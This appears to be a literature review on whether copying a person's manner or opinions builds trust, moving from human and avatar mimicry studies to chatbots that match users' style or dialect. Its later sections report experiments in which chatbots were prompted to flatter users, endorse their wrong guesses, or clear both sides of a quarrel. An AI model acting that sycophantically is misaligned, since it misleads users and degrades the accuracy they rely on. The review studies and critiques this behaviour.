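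Hale and Hamilton (2016) then ran a stricter test in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*. Participants and an avatar took turns describing photographs, while the avatar either mirrored the participant's head and torso movements or played a recording. In the first study, each person met one avatar that copied and one that didn't. Among the 50 people in the analysis, average rapport was .69 for the copying avatar and .63 for the other. The gap was about 0.4 of a standard deviation (partial η² = .10, so copying accounted for about a tenth of the variation not explained by other factors). Average trust was .65 for the copying avatar and .62 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

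Before the second study, Hale and Hamilton publicly registered their predictions and analysis so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They used data from 40 European or East Asian participants, who each met four avatars. Two avatars looked European and two looked East Asian, and one in each pair copied the participant. This time copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on whether people followed an avatar's advice in a virtual maze. The effect on rapport fell to a partial η² of .03, and the data were 3.74 times as likely if copying had no effect as if it had one. Trust rose slightly, but not significantly (p = .06).

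Hale and Hamilton consider the second study more definitive and suspect that the first result was a false positive. That seems right, because they designed the second study to detect an effect of the size they had found in the first. But the second study supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that copying head and torso movements doesn't by itself do much for an avatar. A waitress who repeats an order could still benefit, because words carry more information than nods.

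It also made no difference whether the avatar appeared to belong to the participant's own group. This doesn't rule out the group explanation, because the experiment varied who did the copying but not whether the copied feature marked a group. A tilt of the head isn't tied to being European or East Asian in the way that an accent is tied to a place. Hale and Hamilton also mention a study in which Jewish Israelis showed more empathy toward Palestinians after a Palestinian avatar had copied them, so an outsider's copying doesn't always arouse suspicion.

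### What happens when people notice

William Maddux, a social psychologist at the business school INSEAD, warned in the HuffPost article that people will notice if you copy them too much. The avatar studies show who notices, but they provide little evidence that those people resent being copied, though it seems like common sense that they would.

People are much less likely to notice being copied when the copying is delayed for longer. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people (30.5%) noticed when the avatar copied them after one second, and 1 of 26 (3.8%) noticed after three. In the second study, 8 of 48 people noticed the copying after a three-second delay. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, found that people were more likely to notice when an agent mirrored their head movements than when it copied them without reversing left and right, or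 moved its head along a different axis.

When people don't notice it, copying can make a machine seem human. In another experiment in the 2008 paper, pairs of people took a simple version of the Turing test, in which they had to tell another person from a computer by movement in one dimension. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance because they tended to mistake it for the human.

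Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who noticed the avatar copying them, so the reported ratings come only from people who hadn't noticed. They had good reasons, since someone who has noticed the copying may guess what the experiment is about and answer accordingly, and too few people noticed to analyse in detail. But without those people's ratings, these results don't bear on mockery.

Leaving out the people who notice the copying can also make it look more beneficial than it is. This is a particular risk when one group meets a copying avatar and another doesn't, as in the Bailenson and Yee experiment, because only people in the first group can notice being copied. In an invented example, 30 people don't notice the copying and rate the avatar 5 out of 7 on average, while another eight notice and rate it 3. The average for all 38 is (30 × 5 + 8 × 3) ÷ 38, or about 4.6. If the control group's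 average is also 4.6, copying hasn't raised the avatar's rating overall, but a researcher who leaves out the eight will report a gain of 0.4.

Some indirect evidence suggests that noticing the copying isn't the only reason people dislike a mimic. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* compared two ways for an avatar to copy someone facing it. If you raise your right hand, a mirroring avatar raises its left, as a reflection would, while an "anatomical" mimic raises its own right. People rated the anatomical mimic worse than both the mirroring avatar and an avatar that didn't copy them. Yet mirroring seems easier to notice, based on the 2008 results, so if noticing were the main reason people disliked a mimic, they should have rated the mirroring avatar worst. This comparison combines two experiments with different avatars, so it is suggestive at best.

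### How it looks to other people

An onlooker may judge a mimic more harshly than the person being copied does. The Association for Psychological Science's *When It's An Error To Mirror* describes work by psychologists Liam Kavanagh and Piotr Winkielman and philosophers Chris Suhler and Patricia Churchland, who pointed out that real conversations often have an audience.

In a 2011 study, participants watched two videotaped interviews and rated each interviewee's competence, trustworthiness and likeability. One interviewee copied the interviewer's mannerisms and the other did not. Some participants saw a cordial interviewer, and others saw a condescending one. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* summarizes the main result: onlookers considered people less socially competent if they copied an unpleasant person.

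The interviewee might have moved awkwardly while copying and been rated lower for that. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with the interviewer cropped out of the picture, according to the figure caption quoted by Bownds (2011). Viewers saw the same gestures but couldn't see that they were copies, so any remaining difference in ratings would have to come from the gestures themselves.

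The onlookers' reaction makes sense if copying is a sign of wanting to get along with someone. Wanting to get along with a pleasant interviewer is reasonable, but wanting to get along with one who treats you with contempt looks like poor judgment or weakness. The onlookers were therefore penalizing ingratiation, not mockery. An onlooker who thought the interviewee was making fun of a condescending interviewer might have been impressed.

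### Did anyone measure mockery?

None of these experiments asked people whether they felt mocked. Participants rated rapport, trust, competence or how cold they felt, and customers left tips. A poor result on any of these could mean that the copying seemed mocking, but also that it seemed patronizing, ingratiating or just strange. The editorial *Interpersonal skills* says that mimicry may signal either empathy or mockery and that its amount and timing may help people tell which. It leaves the question of which cues people use to future research.

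Even the complaint that the fullest version of the Ontario talk was patronizing doesn't show that it sounded like mockery. A patronizing speaker may mean well but thinks the listener needs special treatment, while a mocking speaker wants to make the listener look ridiculous. Testing for each requires a different question, such as "Did the speaker think you wouldn't understand?" for patronizing and "Was the speaker making fun of you?" for mockery.

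People also have to notice that they are being copied before they can feel mocked, though copying they don't notice can still make them dislike the copier. An experiment that excludes everyone who noticed the copying therefore excludes everyone who could have felt mocked. The function-word studies have much the same limitation, since hardly anyone notices a change in how often a partner says "the".

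Noticing the copying can't be enough to make it sound like mockery, because restaurant customers hear the waitress repeat their order and still tip her more. She has an obvious reason to repeat it, and her job makes it normal. If a stranger at the next table repeated the same words in the same voice, the customer would look for another reason, and mockery would be one of the first to come to mind. On present evidence, whether copying fits the speaker's role and manner is the best guide to whether people will welcome it, and a much better one than how close the copy is.

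## Do chatbots gain or lose when they copy a user's way of writing?

Experiments so far give developers little reason to make a chatbot copy its user's style. Two small studies from 2019 had favourable results, but neither is strong evidence. In a larger experiment in 2025, people were more satisfied with a chatbot that had one fixed style than with one that kept adjusting to them. Chatbots that write in the dialect or slang of a user's group please some people and strike others as fake or mocking. It's unclear whether people object to the copying itself or to the way chatbots do it.

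### The hopeful results of 2019

Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues (2019), in *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*, asked whether people trust a voice assistant more when it is as chatty as they are. Twenty people, 17 of them men, planned an imaginary evening out by asking an assistant for directions, the weather and so on. An experimenter behind a screen ran the assistant, scored each request from 1 to 5 for chattiness and picked a reply with the same score. The assistant therefore mirrored the user fully, but only in chattiness. The least chatty weather report was "74 and clear." The chattiest began "Well, my sources are telling me" and advised against bringing a jacket.

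Average trust rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 after it, on a seven-point scale. But everyone used the mirroring assistant last, after a chatty one and a terse one, and the study had no comparison group without it. People also gave their first rating before using the study's assistant, so the rise may only mean that an assistant with a human operator worked better than they expected.

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a control group. Thirty people talked to a voice agent for about 18 minutes on subjects such as films and a trip to London. For half of them, the agent matched its speech to their last five utterances on features such as pronoun use, utterance length, speech rate, pitch and loudness. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the interaction (p = .84) or in how much they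 trusted the agent (p = .22).

The researchers then divided people by conversational style. "High-consideration" speakers, who pause longer and speak more moderately, rated the matching agent 4.56 for trust and the other agent 3.6. "High-involvement" speakers, who talk faster and louder and overlap with others, gave ratings of 4.3 and 4.36. The paper's claim that matching builds trust rests on the high-consideration speakers, and there were only nine of them in one group and five in the other. The difference in how the two kinds of speaker responded was also not statistically significant (p = .079), so the claim is still a hypothesis to test on more people.

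Hoegen and colleagues also noticed a danger in copying a user continuously. If the agent gives a frustrating answer, the user's style may change, and the agent will then match the frustrated style, which may frustrate the user more.

An agent can resemble its user without copying them. Hoegen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shamekhi and colleagues in which no single conversational style worked best, and people liked whichever agent shared their own. Such an agent can keep the same style throughout.

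### A chatbot that kept adjusting

Brandt and Wang (2025) ran a larger and more careful test in *The Adaptation Paradox*. They had 162 American adults chat by text for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Some people got a static version with a single instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal." The others got an adaptive version, and nobody knew which one they had.

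Before each reply, software in the adaptive version analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a plain English instruction, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response." It then put this instruction in front of the model's other instructions. The chatbot therefore worked from a short description of the user's manner instead of copying the user's word rates directly, which left the model a lot of room for interpretation.

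The researchers combined the two styles with three avatar conditions: no picture, a choice of ready-made animal pictures, or a picture generated from the user's description. That made six groups of about 27 people each.

People were more satisfied with the static style than the adaptive one (d = 0.35, p = .009), contrary to the researchers' prediction. A randomly chosen person from the static group would be more satisfied than one from the adaptive group about 60% of the time. People also found the static chatbot more personalized (p = .046) and more humanlike (p = .022). The difference in trust fell just short of significance (p = .056), and there were no significant differences in rapport, engagement or social presence (the sense that someone is there).

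The oddest result was that the static chatbot scored higher than the adaptive one on seeming to adapt its style to the way the person was talking, with averages of 4.14 and 3.74 out of 5. Brandt and Wang report this difference as d = 0.48, although their means and standard deviations give a slightly smaller value, about 0.43.

These results need some caution, because testing seven outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. Brandt and Wang corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method in a side analysis of conversation topics, but they report the style results uncorrected. The same correction would raise the p-value for satisfaction from .009 to .063, and none of the seven p-values would stay below .05. The loss from adapting may therefore be smaller than it looks, or absent. Even so, the experiment found no sign of the gain the researchers expected.

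The avatar results only partly support the paper's broader message that users respond better to visible control than to hidden mimicry. People who designed an avatar reported more rapport than people who chose a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no avatar. The effect of style also didn't depend significantly on the avatar.

### How much did each version match?

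To measure matching, Brandt and Wang compared how often the user and the chatbot used nine kinds of function word. They adapted a standard formula, which gives a score for each kind:

similarity = 1 − |user's share − chatbot's share| ÷ (user's share + chatbot's share)

If pronouns make up 12% of the user's words and 8% of the chatbot's, the similarity for pronouns is 1 − 4 ÷ 20, or .8. The overall score is the average for the nine kinds of word, and 1 means that both use every kind at the same rate. Unlike Muir and colleagues' measure, this one captures only resemblance, so the score also rises when the user starts to write more like the chatbot.

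Average matching didn't differ significantly between the static and adaptive chatbots. Over the conversation, matching declined with the static chatbot and held up better with the adaptive one, by about .006 per turn. That adds up to only .06 over ten turns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

So the static chatbot also matched its users. A language model responds to the text it is given, and Blevins found that ChatGPT matched its users' function words without special instructions. People who gave the static version 4.14 for adapting to them may have been partly right. The experiment compared a language model's usual matching with the same matching plus a stream of extra instructions.

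The experiment can't show how much matching is best, because the researchers didn't set out to vary the degree of matching, and the degree they measured was about the same in both versions. Partial matching might work better than full matching in a chatbot, or the reverse.

### Unstable, or too close?

Brandt and Wang think the adaptive style failed because it made the chatbot's character seem unstable. People expect a conversational partner to stay recognizably the same across messages. If the tone keeps shifting for no reason they can see, the shifts may seem random, even when each one brings the chatbot closer to their own style. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot copied people too closely.

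The measurements count against the rival explanation, that the adaptive chatbot failed because it matched its users too closely. On average, it did not match them significantly more closely, and its users felt that it had adapted to them less. Brandt and Wang call the failure a form of overaccommodation, which fits badly with these findings.

But a model could still overshoot on tone, because the instructions concerned tone and the measure covers only function words. A model told to be casual might add jokes, slang and exclamation marks when the user has typed none. The function-word score would hardly change, and the user might find the chatbot overfamiliar without thinking of it as adaptation.

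Very close copying may disturb people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) mentions a study in which researchers further trained language models on individuals' social media data. Many participants called the resulting models creepy, invasive and uncanny. However, such a model may reproduce what a person has talked about as well as how they talk, so the discomfort may have had more to do with privacy than with style.

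There is little direct evidence for instability either. Brandt and Wang arrived at the explanation through exploratory analysis and say that it needs a separate experiment. Their survey included a question about whether the chatbot "used a consistent language style throughout the conversation," but the paper doesn't report the result. Each instruction was based on five messages, and a new message replaced only one of them, which should have made the changes more gradual. But a small change in the user's word counts could have switched the instruction from "casual" to "formal," and the reply would then have changed abruptly.

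The adaptive chatbot may have satisfied people less because it was sometimes less friendly. The static chatbot was friendly to everybody, whereas someone who typed short, flat messages to the adaptive one may have got short, flat replies. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots that helped people find an embassy on a map. One was warm and supportive, the other was brief and direct, and neither tried to copy its users. People were more satisfied with the friendly one. If adapting sometimes replaced a friendly tone with a cooler one, satisfaction would fall whether or not anyone noticed the shifts. This seems at least as likely as instability, and may make both earlier explanations unnecessary.

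An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some people a chatbot that follows the style instructions generated for somebody else. They would get the same shifts and mixture of tones, but without the matching. If they liked this chatbot more than the adaptive one, close copying would be the problem; otherwise it would not. Bailenson and Yee used the same kind of control with their avatar. Another group could get a chatbot that matches the user's style once, early on, and then keeps it. If that version did well, the problem would be the shifting rather than the resemblance.

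### Writing in the dialect or slang of the user's group

A chatbot seems most likely to sound mocking when it borrows speech that marks a group. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered very difficult questions about details, such as how many bounce passes the players made. Two simulated agents offered help, one in standard American English and the other in the person's dialect or slang.

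The agents gave only the opening of a reply, such as "Yasss queen! I would lean it's", and never an answer. People chose between using the agent's response and working out the answer themselves, so relying on an agent meant accepting an unseen answer based on the first few words of the reply. People believed they would gain points for relying on a correct answer and lose points for relying on a wrong one.

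The main comparisons below cover the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of queer slang who recognized the dialect or slang the agent was trying to use.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance on the standard English agent** | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| **Reliance on the dialect or slang agent** | 68.4% | 68.7% (difference not significant) |
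| **Trust** | Higher for standard English (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| **Satisfaction** | Higher for standard English (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| **Frustration** | Lower with standard English (d = 0.22) | Lower with standard English (d = 0.25) |
| **Social presence** | No significant difference | Higher for slang (d = 0.23) |
| **Share who preferred standard English** | 70% | 50% |

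Speakers of African American English trusted the dialect agent less, were less satisfied with it and relied on it less, although reliance fell by only about 3.5 percentage points. When the agent used slang, users of queer slang felt more strongly that someone was there, but they also found the agent more frustrating and didn't rely on it more.

People who trusted an agent more also tended to rely on it more, but the correlations were only between .26 and .39, so trust accounted for at most about 15% of the differences in reliance. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked to chatbots about giving to charity. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to donate more after talking to them. So a chatbot that loses a little trust by copying its users won't necessarily lose influence over them.

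### Did anyone feel mocked?

Basoah and colleagues asked people to explain which agent they preferred, and some brought up mockery unprompted. One user of queer slang wrote that the agent "seems to be making a mockery" of LGBT people. A speaker of African American English thought the dialect agent sounded "like a joke and not natural." Participants in the human mimicry experiments were never asked about mockery, so these comments are some of the only direct evidence that copying can sound like mockery.

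Few people said they felt mocked, however. The researchers labelled 5.3% of the comments from users of queer slang "disrespectful" and 32% "positive emotions," including one from a person who enjoyed being called diva. They labelled only 1.4% of the comments from speakers of African American English "disrespectful." The researchers didn't ask everyone directly, so more people may have felt mocked than mentioned it.

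Stigma may explain better than mockery why speakers of African American English trusted the dialect agent less. One thought the standard agent sounded intelligent and the dialect agent sounded as if it didn't know "proper English." The most common label for the standard agent was "comprehensible." The women who wrote more for an interviewer with a BBC accent may also have been responding to prestige.

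Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two groups reacted differently because people often learn African American English at home as a first language but usually pick up queer slang later in life. A chatbot that uses the language someone grew up with may seem to be claiming a closer connection to them than one that uses slang they learned later. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but the researchers didn't design the study to compare the two groups.

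These agents also didn't copy anyone in particular. Everyone in a group saw phrases from the same short list. People read the questions in standard English and answered by clicking, so the agent had none of their writing to copy. The slang came from asking GPT-4 to write like well-known drag performers such as RuPaul, so the agent had adjusted to a stereotype, like the nurse who uses baby talk. A reserved person who uses some queer slang with friends would still have got "Work it, diva!" in reply to a question about a basketball. One participant complained that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly."

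People seem more relaxed about a chatbot that picks up words from their messages. *Generative Confidants* (2026) analysed 75 conversations from 22 people who used chatbots for emotional support. With ten of them, the chatbot adopted words, names and ways of talking that they liked. It answered one person's "lol" with "LOL" and called others "mate" or "brother." But some had asked the chatbot to be more conversational, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the copying itself made anyone trust the chatbot more.

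### Trying more than one degree

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) compared low, medium and high amounts of African American English in 100 scripted conversations between a user and someone in a role such as receptionist, teacher or doctor. Language models rewrote that person's lines to vary the amount of dialect. The raters were students who had grown up around the dialect and used it often. Twelve judged the written versions and eight judged the spoken ones.

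In writing, the standard English version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Scores generally fell as the amount of dialect rose. Even so, raters didn't find any version particularly offensive.

The results were different for speech. Four versions used an African American voice, with wording that ranged from standard English to heavy dialect. The version with standard wording scored higher on every measure than a standard American voice with the same wording. The version with a little dialect also scored higher than the standard American voice on warmth, similarity to the rater and the raters' wish to talk to it. The version with heavy dialect scored lower than the standard American voice on most measures.

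The raters seem to have preferred partial convergence across features, since they liked a familiar accent without heavy dialect better than the two together or neither. Because the accent did best on its own, the result also counts against the idea that people generally dislike borrowed accents, which was one possible reason for the poor ratings of the Ontario talk that converged most fully.

The heaviest version differed in more than the amount of dialect, though. Its prompt told the models to produce speech that outsiders would find difficult to understand. They did this mainly by respelling words to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn on average. Raters thought this version kept less of the original meaning and was less grammatical. They also noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman. A fluent speaker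 who used just as much dialect might have scored much better. The Ontario experiment had a similar weakness because it used only one speaker.

The raters were also onlookers, and the customer in the scripts wrote standard English and, in the spoken versions, had a standard American voice. A receptionist who answers in heavy dialect is diverging from that customer, even if the rater speaks the dialect. This could help explain the low scores for suitability, but it can't explain everything, because raters liked the African American voice, which also differed from the customer's.

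No experiment published in 2026 appears to have had a chatbot match its users' own style to several degrees. Derner and colleagues used a fairly similar method, but they compared two fixed styles. Chatbots suit such an experiment because a researcher can set how much of the gap between its usual style and the user's a chatbot closes, without relying on an actor. The five levels of chattiness that Metcalf and colleagues used would do for a first attempt. If the assistant normally answers at level 3 and someone asks a question at level 5, it could reply at level 3, 4 or 5, closing none, half or all of the gap. It would then close the same share for the rest of the conversation. If someone asks at level 4, it could also overshoot by replying at level 5.

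## Do users trust a chatbot less when it adopts their opinions?

Usually they don't. In most experiments, people trusted a chatbot that took their side at least as much as one that challenged them. Trust fell most clearly when people asked factual questions and the chatbot simply endorsed their guesses. There is also some evidence that agreement seems less sincere when it comes with compliments or a chummy tone.

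### Agreement with and without compliments

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) used a design much like Giles and Smith's Ontario experiment. Sun and Wang combined two stances with two manners to make four versions of a chatbot, and 224 people each discussed driverless cars with one version for about six minutes.

Every version began with a neutral overview of the benefits and risks of driverless cars and asked for the user's opinion. The adaptive versions then supported that opinion, giving only the benefits to people who liked driverless cars and only the risks to people who didn't. The balanced versions kept giving both sides. Half of the chatbots praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other half used a professional tone without praise.

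Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying whether it seemed artificial, insincere or out to please. When the chatbot gave compliments, the adaptive version scored 3.55 out of 7 and the balanced version scored 4.03. Without compliments, the adaptive version scored higher, at 4.09 compared with 3.71.

The chatbot that both agreed with users and flattered them did worst, as did the speaker in Ontario who matched the listener in everything. But complimenting users isn't a way of matching them, since they hadn't praised anybody.

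The reversal is also small. The interaction between stance and manner was significant (p = .033) but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Based on the published standard errors, the gap of .48 with compliments has a standard error of about .28 and the gap of .38 without them about .29, so neither gap would be significant by itself. This is some evidence that compliments change how people respond to agreement, but much weaker evidence that agreeing makes a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic or a neutral one more authentic.

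Sun and Wang conclude that the same reversal holds for trust. They base this on mediation analysis, which estimates how much the change in authenticity would change trust, rather than on a direct comparison of the four groups' trust ratings. For cognitive trust (whether the chatbot seemed reliable, informed and expert), compliments shifted the effect of adapting by .16 points on a seven-point scale. If that shift is divided in proportion to the two authenticity gaps, adapting would lower trust in the complimentary chatbot by about .09 points and raise trust in the neutral one by about .07.

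Adapting also affected trust by making people feel less irritated and look for fewer flaws. They averaged 2.09 on this measure with the adapting chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one. Sun and Wang estimate that this difference raised cognitive trust by .25 points. This estimate and the earlier one come from separate analyses, so they can't strictly be added together. But this one is much larger, which suggests that even the flattering chatbot may have gained a little trust overall by agreeing.

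Participants barely noticed some of the differences between the chatbots. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral versions 4.81. They rated the balanced chatbots 4.01 for adapting to their opinions, not far below the 4.58 they gave the adaptive ones. Brandt and Wang's participants similarly thought a chatbot with a fixed style was adapting to them.

Like the chatbot that agreed with users, the balanced one had no independent stance. It listed pros and cons without reaching a conclusion, so the experiment compared agreement with neutrality. Some people may have found the balanced chatbot artificial because it never took a position.

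The written comments show how differently people can interpret agreement. Among those who used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot, 26 were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man who used the neutral, adaptive chatbot noticed that it agreed with him but thought this was because he "was making good points about the future of driverless cars," although its instructions would have made it agree with bad points too.

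### Agreeing more than a chatbot already does

Sun and Wang compared chatbots that adapted with chatbots that didn't. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested several degrees of agreement using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user gave it a reason. A mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user before raising any concern, and a highly sycophantic one was told never to say that the user was wrong. A default version had no special instructions.

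Automated tests confirmed that the versions behaved differently. In one, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In another, the researchers gave the model each side's account of the same quarrel and counted how often it told both parties they weren't at fault. In the main experiment, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

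| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Highly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the user's framing** | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| **Clears both parties to a quarrel** | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| **Accuracy under pressure** | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| **Respect, compared with objective** | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| **Satisfaction, compared with objective** | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

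People thought the objective chatbot respected their views less than the highly sycophantic one did, with average ratings of 3.66 and 4.47. They also trusted the objective chatbot less than the default one, with ratings of 3.73 and 4.26. Naveed and Fain report no other significant difference in trust between versions.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the default did not significantly change users' ratings in any of the sycophantic versions. The highly sycophantic version scored only .03 points higher than the default on respect and slightly lower on satisfaction, even though its accuracy under pressure was 51 percentage points lower. Ratings seem to rise between the objective chatbot and the default and then level off.

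The default version had the highest average trust and satisfaction. A clear peak there would have supported the idea that people like partial agreement best, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small decline from the default to the highly sycophantic version. Many ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The default was already quite sycophantic. On one set of opinion questions, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The objective version agreed 54.8% of the time and the highly sycophantic one 89.5%.

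The instructions changed the chatbot's tone along with its opinions. The objective chatbot had to "push back directly," skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic ones had to be warm and validating. Users may have disliked the bluntness more than the disagreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell which it was. A chatbot can disagree without being blunt. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) analysed 452 spoken conversations about feminism in which some versions of GPT-4o had to keep to one side of the argument. The model's manner was almost always accommodating, even though its instructions often put it at odds with the user.

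The people who rated the chatbots also never saw the accuracy results. They discussed policies with no agreed right answer, and the test of accuracy under pressure used other questions and a simulated user. Naveed and Fain measured trust by asking whether people trusted the chatbot's information and reasoning, which they had little means of checking in these conversations. People gave lower ratings to the chatbot that was more accurate in the separate test, but this doesn't show that they would knowingly choose the less accurate one.

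### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

A larger set of experiments found that agreement raised trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied disputes with relatives, housemates and friends. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a situation from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was at fault. In every case, forum users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum users. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

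The researchers divided trust into two parts. Performance trust covers whether the chatbot seems capable and dependable, and moral trust covers whether it seems truthful, considerate and genuine. Both were higher for the chatbot that took the user's side. Performance trust rose by 6% in the imagined disputes and 8% in the real ones, and moral trust rose by 6% and 9%. People were also 13% more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again for similar questions. (They became surer that they had been right, too.)

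These gains may partly reflect how unpleasant the alternative was. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Each gave the same verdict whatever the user had done, so neither had an independent stance. To measure moral trust, the researchers also asked whether the chatbot was considerate and had goodwill. People may find it hard to say yes about a chatbot that has just condemned them, even if they think it reliable.

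Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added another experiment to the version of their work published in *Science*. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but replies that took their side raised trust in both. The researchers also write that their studies lacked a neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If so, people may give a chatbot some credit for agreeing when it simply doesn't object.

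### Agreeing with a wrong answer

An earlier, smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they wrote down a guess, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer, though consulting the chatbot was optional after the first question. Half had the standard ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with their guesses.

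With the standard version, 47 of 50 people (94%) consulted the chatbot and followed its answer every time. Only 29 of 50 (58%) did so with the sycophantic version. Trust ratings also rose after people used the standard version and fell after they used the sycophantic one.

Even the 58% probably overstates how much people trusted the sycophantic chatbot. Carro counted people as trusting it if they typed in the question and followed the answer. But this chatbot endorsed their guess, so someone who ignored its reply and kept that guess would still count as trusting it. This would explain why, of 16 people who followed it on all three questions without ever learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

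Carro excluded 70 of the 170 people who took part. Some hadn't followed instructions, but others had used a sycophantic chatbot that malfunctioned and gave accurate answers. Only one of the two groups could lose people this way, so those who remained in each group may not be comparable. The chatbot's agreement was also highly exaggerated, and Carro says the loss of trust could come from its tone or its substance.

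### Compared with what?

The four sets of results are easier to reconcile once the alternative to agreement is clear.

| | The agreeable chatbot | The alternative | Subject | Trust in the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun and Wang** | Supports the user's view after a balanced opening | Gives both sides | Driverless cars | Estimated effects are small and depend partly on compliments |
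| **Naveed and Fain** | Default or deliberately sycophantic | Pushes back directly | Public policy | Default higher than the alternative; no gain from extra sycophancy |
| **Cheng and colleagues** | Says the user was right | Says the user was wrong | Personal conflicts | Higher |
| **Carro** | Endorses the user's guess | Standard ChatGPT | Factual questions | Lower |

Agreement raised trust most clearly when the alternative was a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, so it may have seemed attractive mainly because the other chatbot put people off. Testing this requires at least three chatbots. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 participants used a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view.

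Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than both of the others, so opposing users seems to reduce their trust in a chatbot. Agreeing with them seems to add little or no trust over being even-handed, since the reinforcing chatbot scored slightly lower than the balanced one.

That would explain the results of Cheng and colleagues and of Naveed and Fain, since both studies compared agreement with some kind of opposition. It also fits the small effects in Sun and Wang's experiment, where the alternative to agreement was balanced. It can't explain Carro's results, because people trusted the standard ChatGPT more than the chatbot that never contradicted them, even though the standard version would have contradicted anyone who guessed wrong.

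### Whether people could check the answer

People may accept contradiction more readily when a question has a right answer that they want to know. Someone who guesses the month of Napoleon's death and then asks a chatbot wants the guess checked, so a chatbot that just repeats it has failed. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may also want a judgment, but has no established answer to compare it with.

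Carro tested one part of this explanation by showing half of each group the correct answers. If sycophancy reduces trust only when it leads to a visible mistake, only people who saw the answers should have lost trust. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, trust ratings fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not for those who didn't (p = .2609).

Carro nevertheless concludes that the loss of trust doesn't depend on being able to check. People's behaviour gives this some support. Each half of the sycophantic group had roughly 25 people. In the half that didn't see the correct answers, 16 followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 13 in the half that did. Both proportions are well below the 94% for the standard ChatGPT. Of those 16, 12 also said they thought the chatbot unreliable because it tended to agree with them.

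The ratings don't settle the question. Chance alone can make one fall significant and the other not, particularly in groups of 25. Carro tests each fall separately, but a proper test would compare them with each other. It seems likely that seeing the answers made people trust the chatbot less, but that some people lost trust without seeing them.

Users make the same complaint outside experiments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) looked at online discussions of ChatGPT and found users who wanted accuracy complaining that it gave in to their corrections whether or not the corrections were right. One wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." But users reported a problem with trust in only about 1.29% of the discussions. Sycophancy may seldom reduce trust in a chatbot by much, or users may seldom notice it.

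### Praise and warmth

Researchers have tested the effect of manner more directly, in Sun and Wang's experiment and in a less prominent part of the work by Cheng and colleagues. For the imagined disputes, Cheng's team wrote each reply in two styles with the same content. One was neutral and machine-like, and the other sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you."

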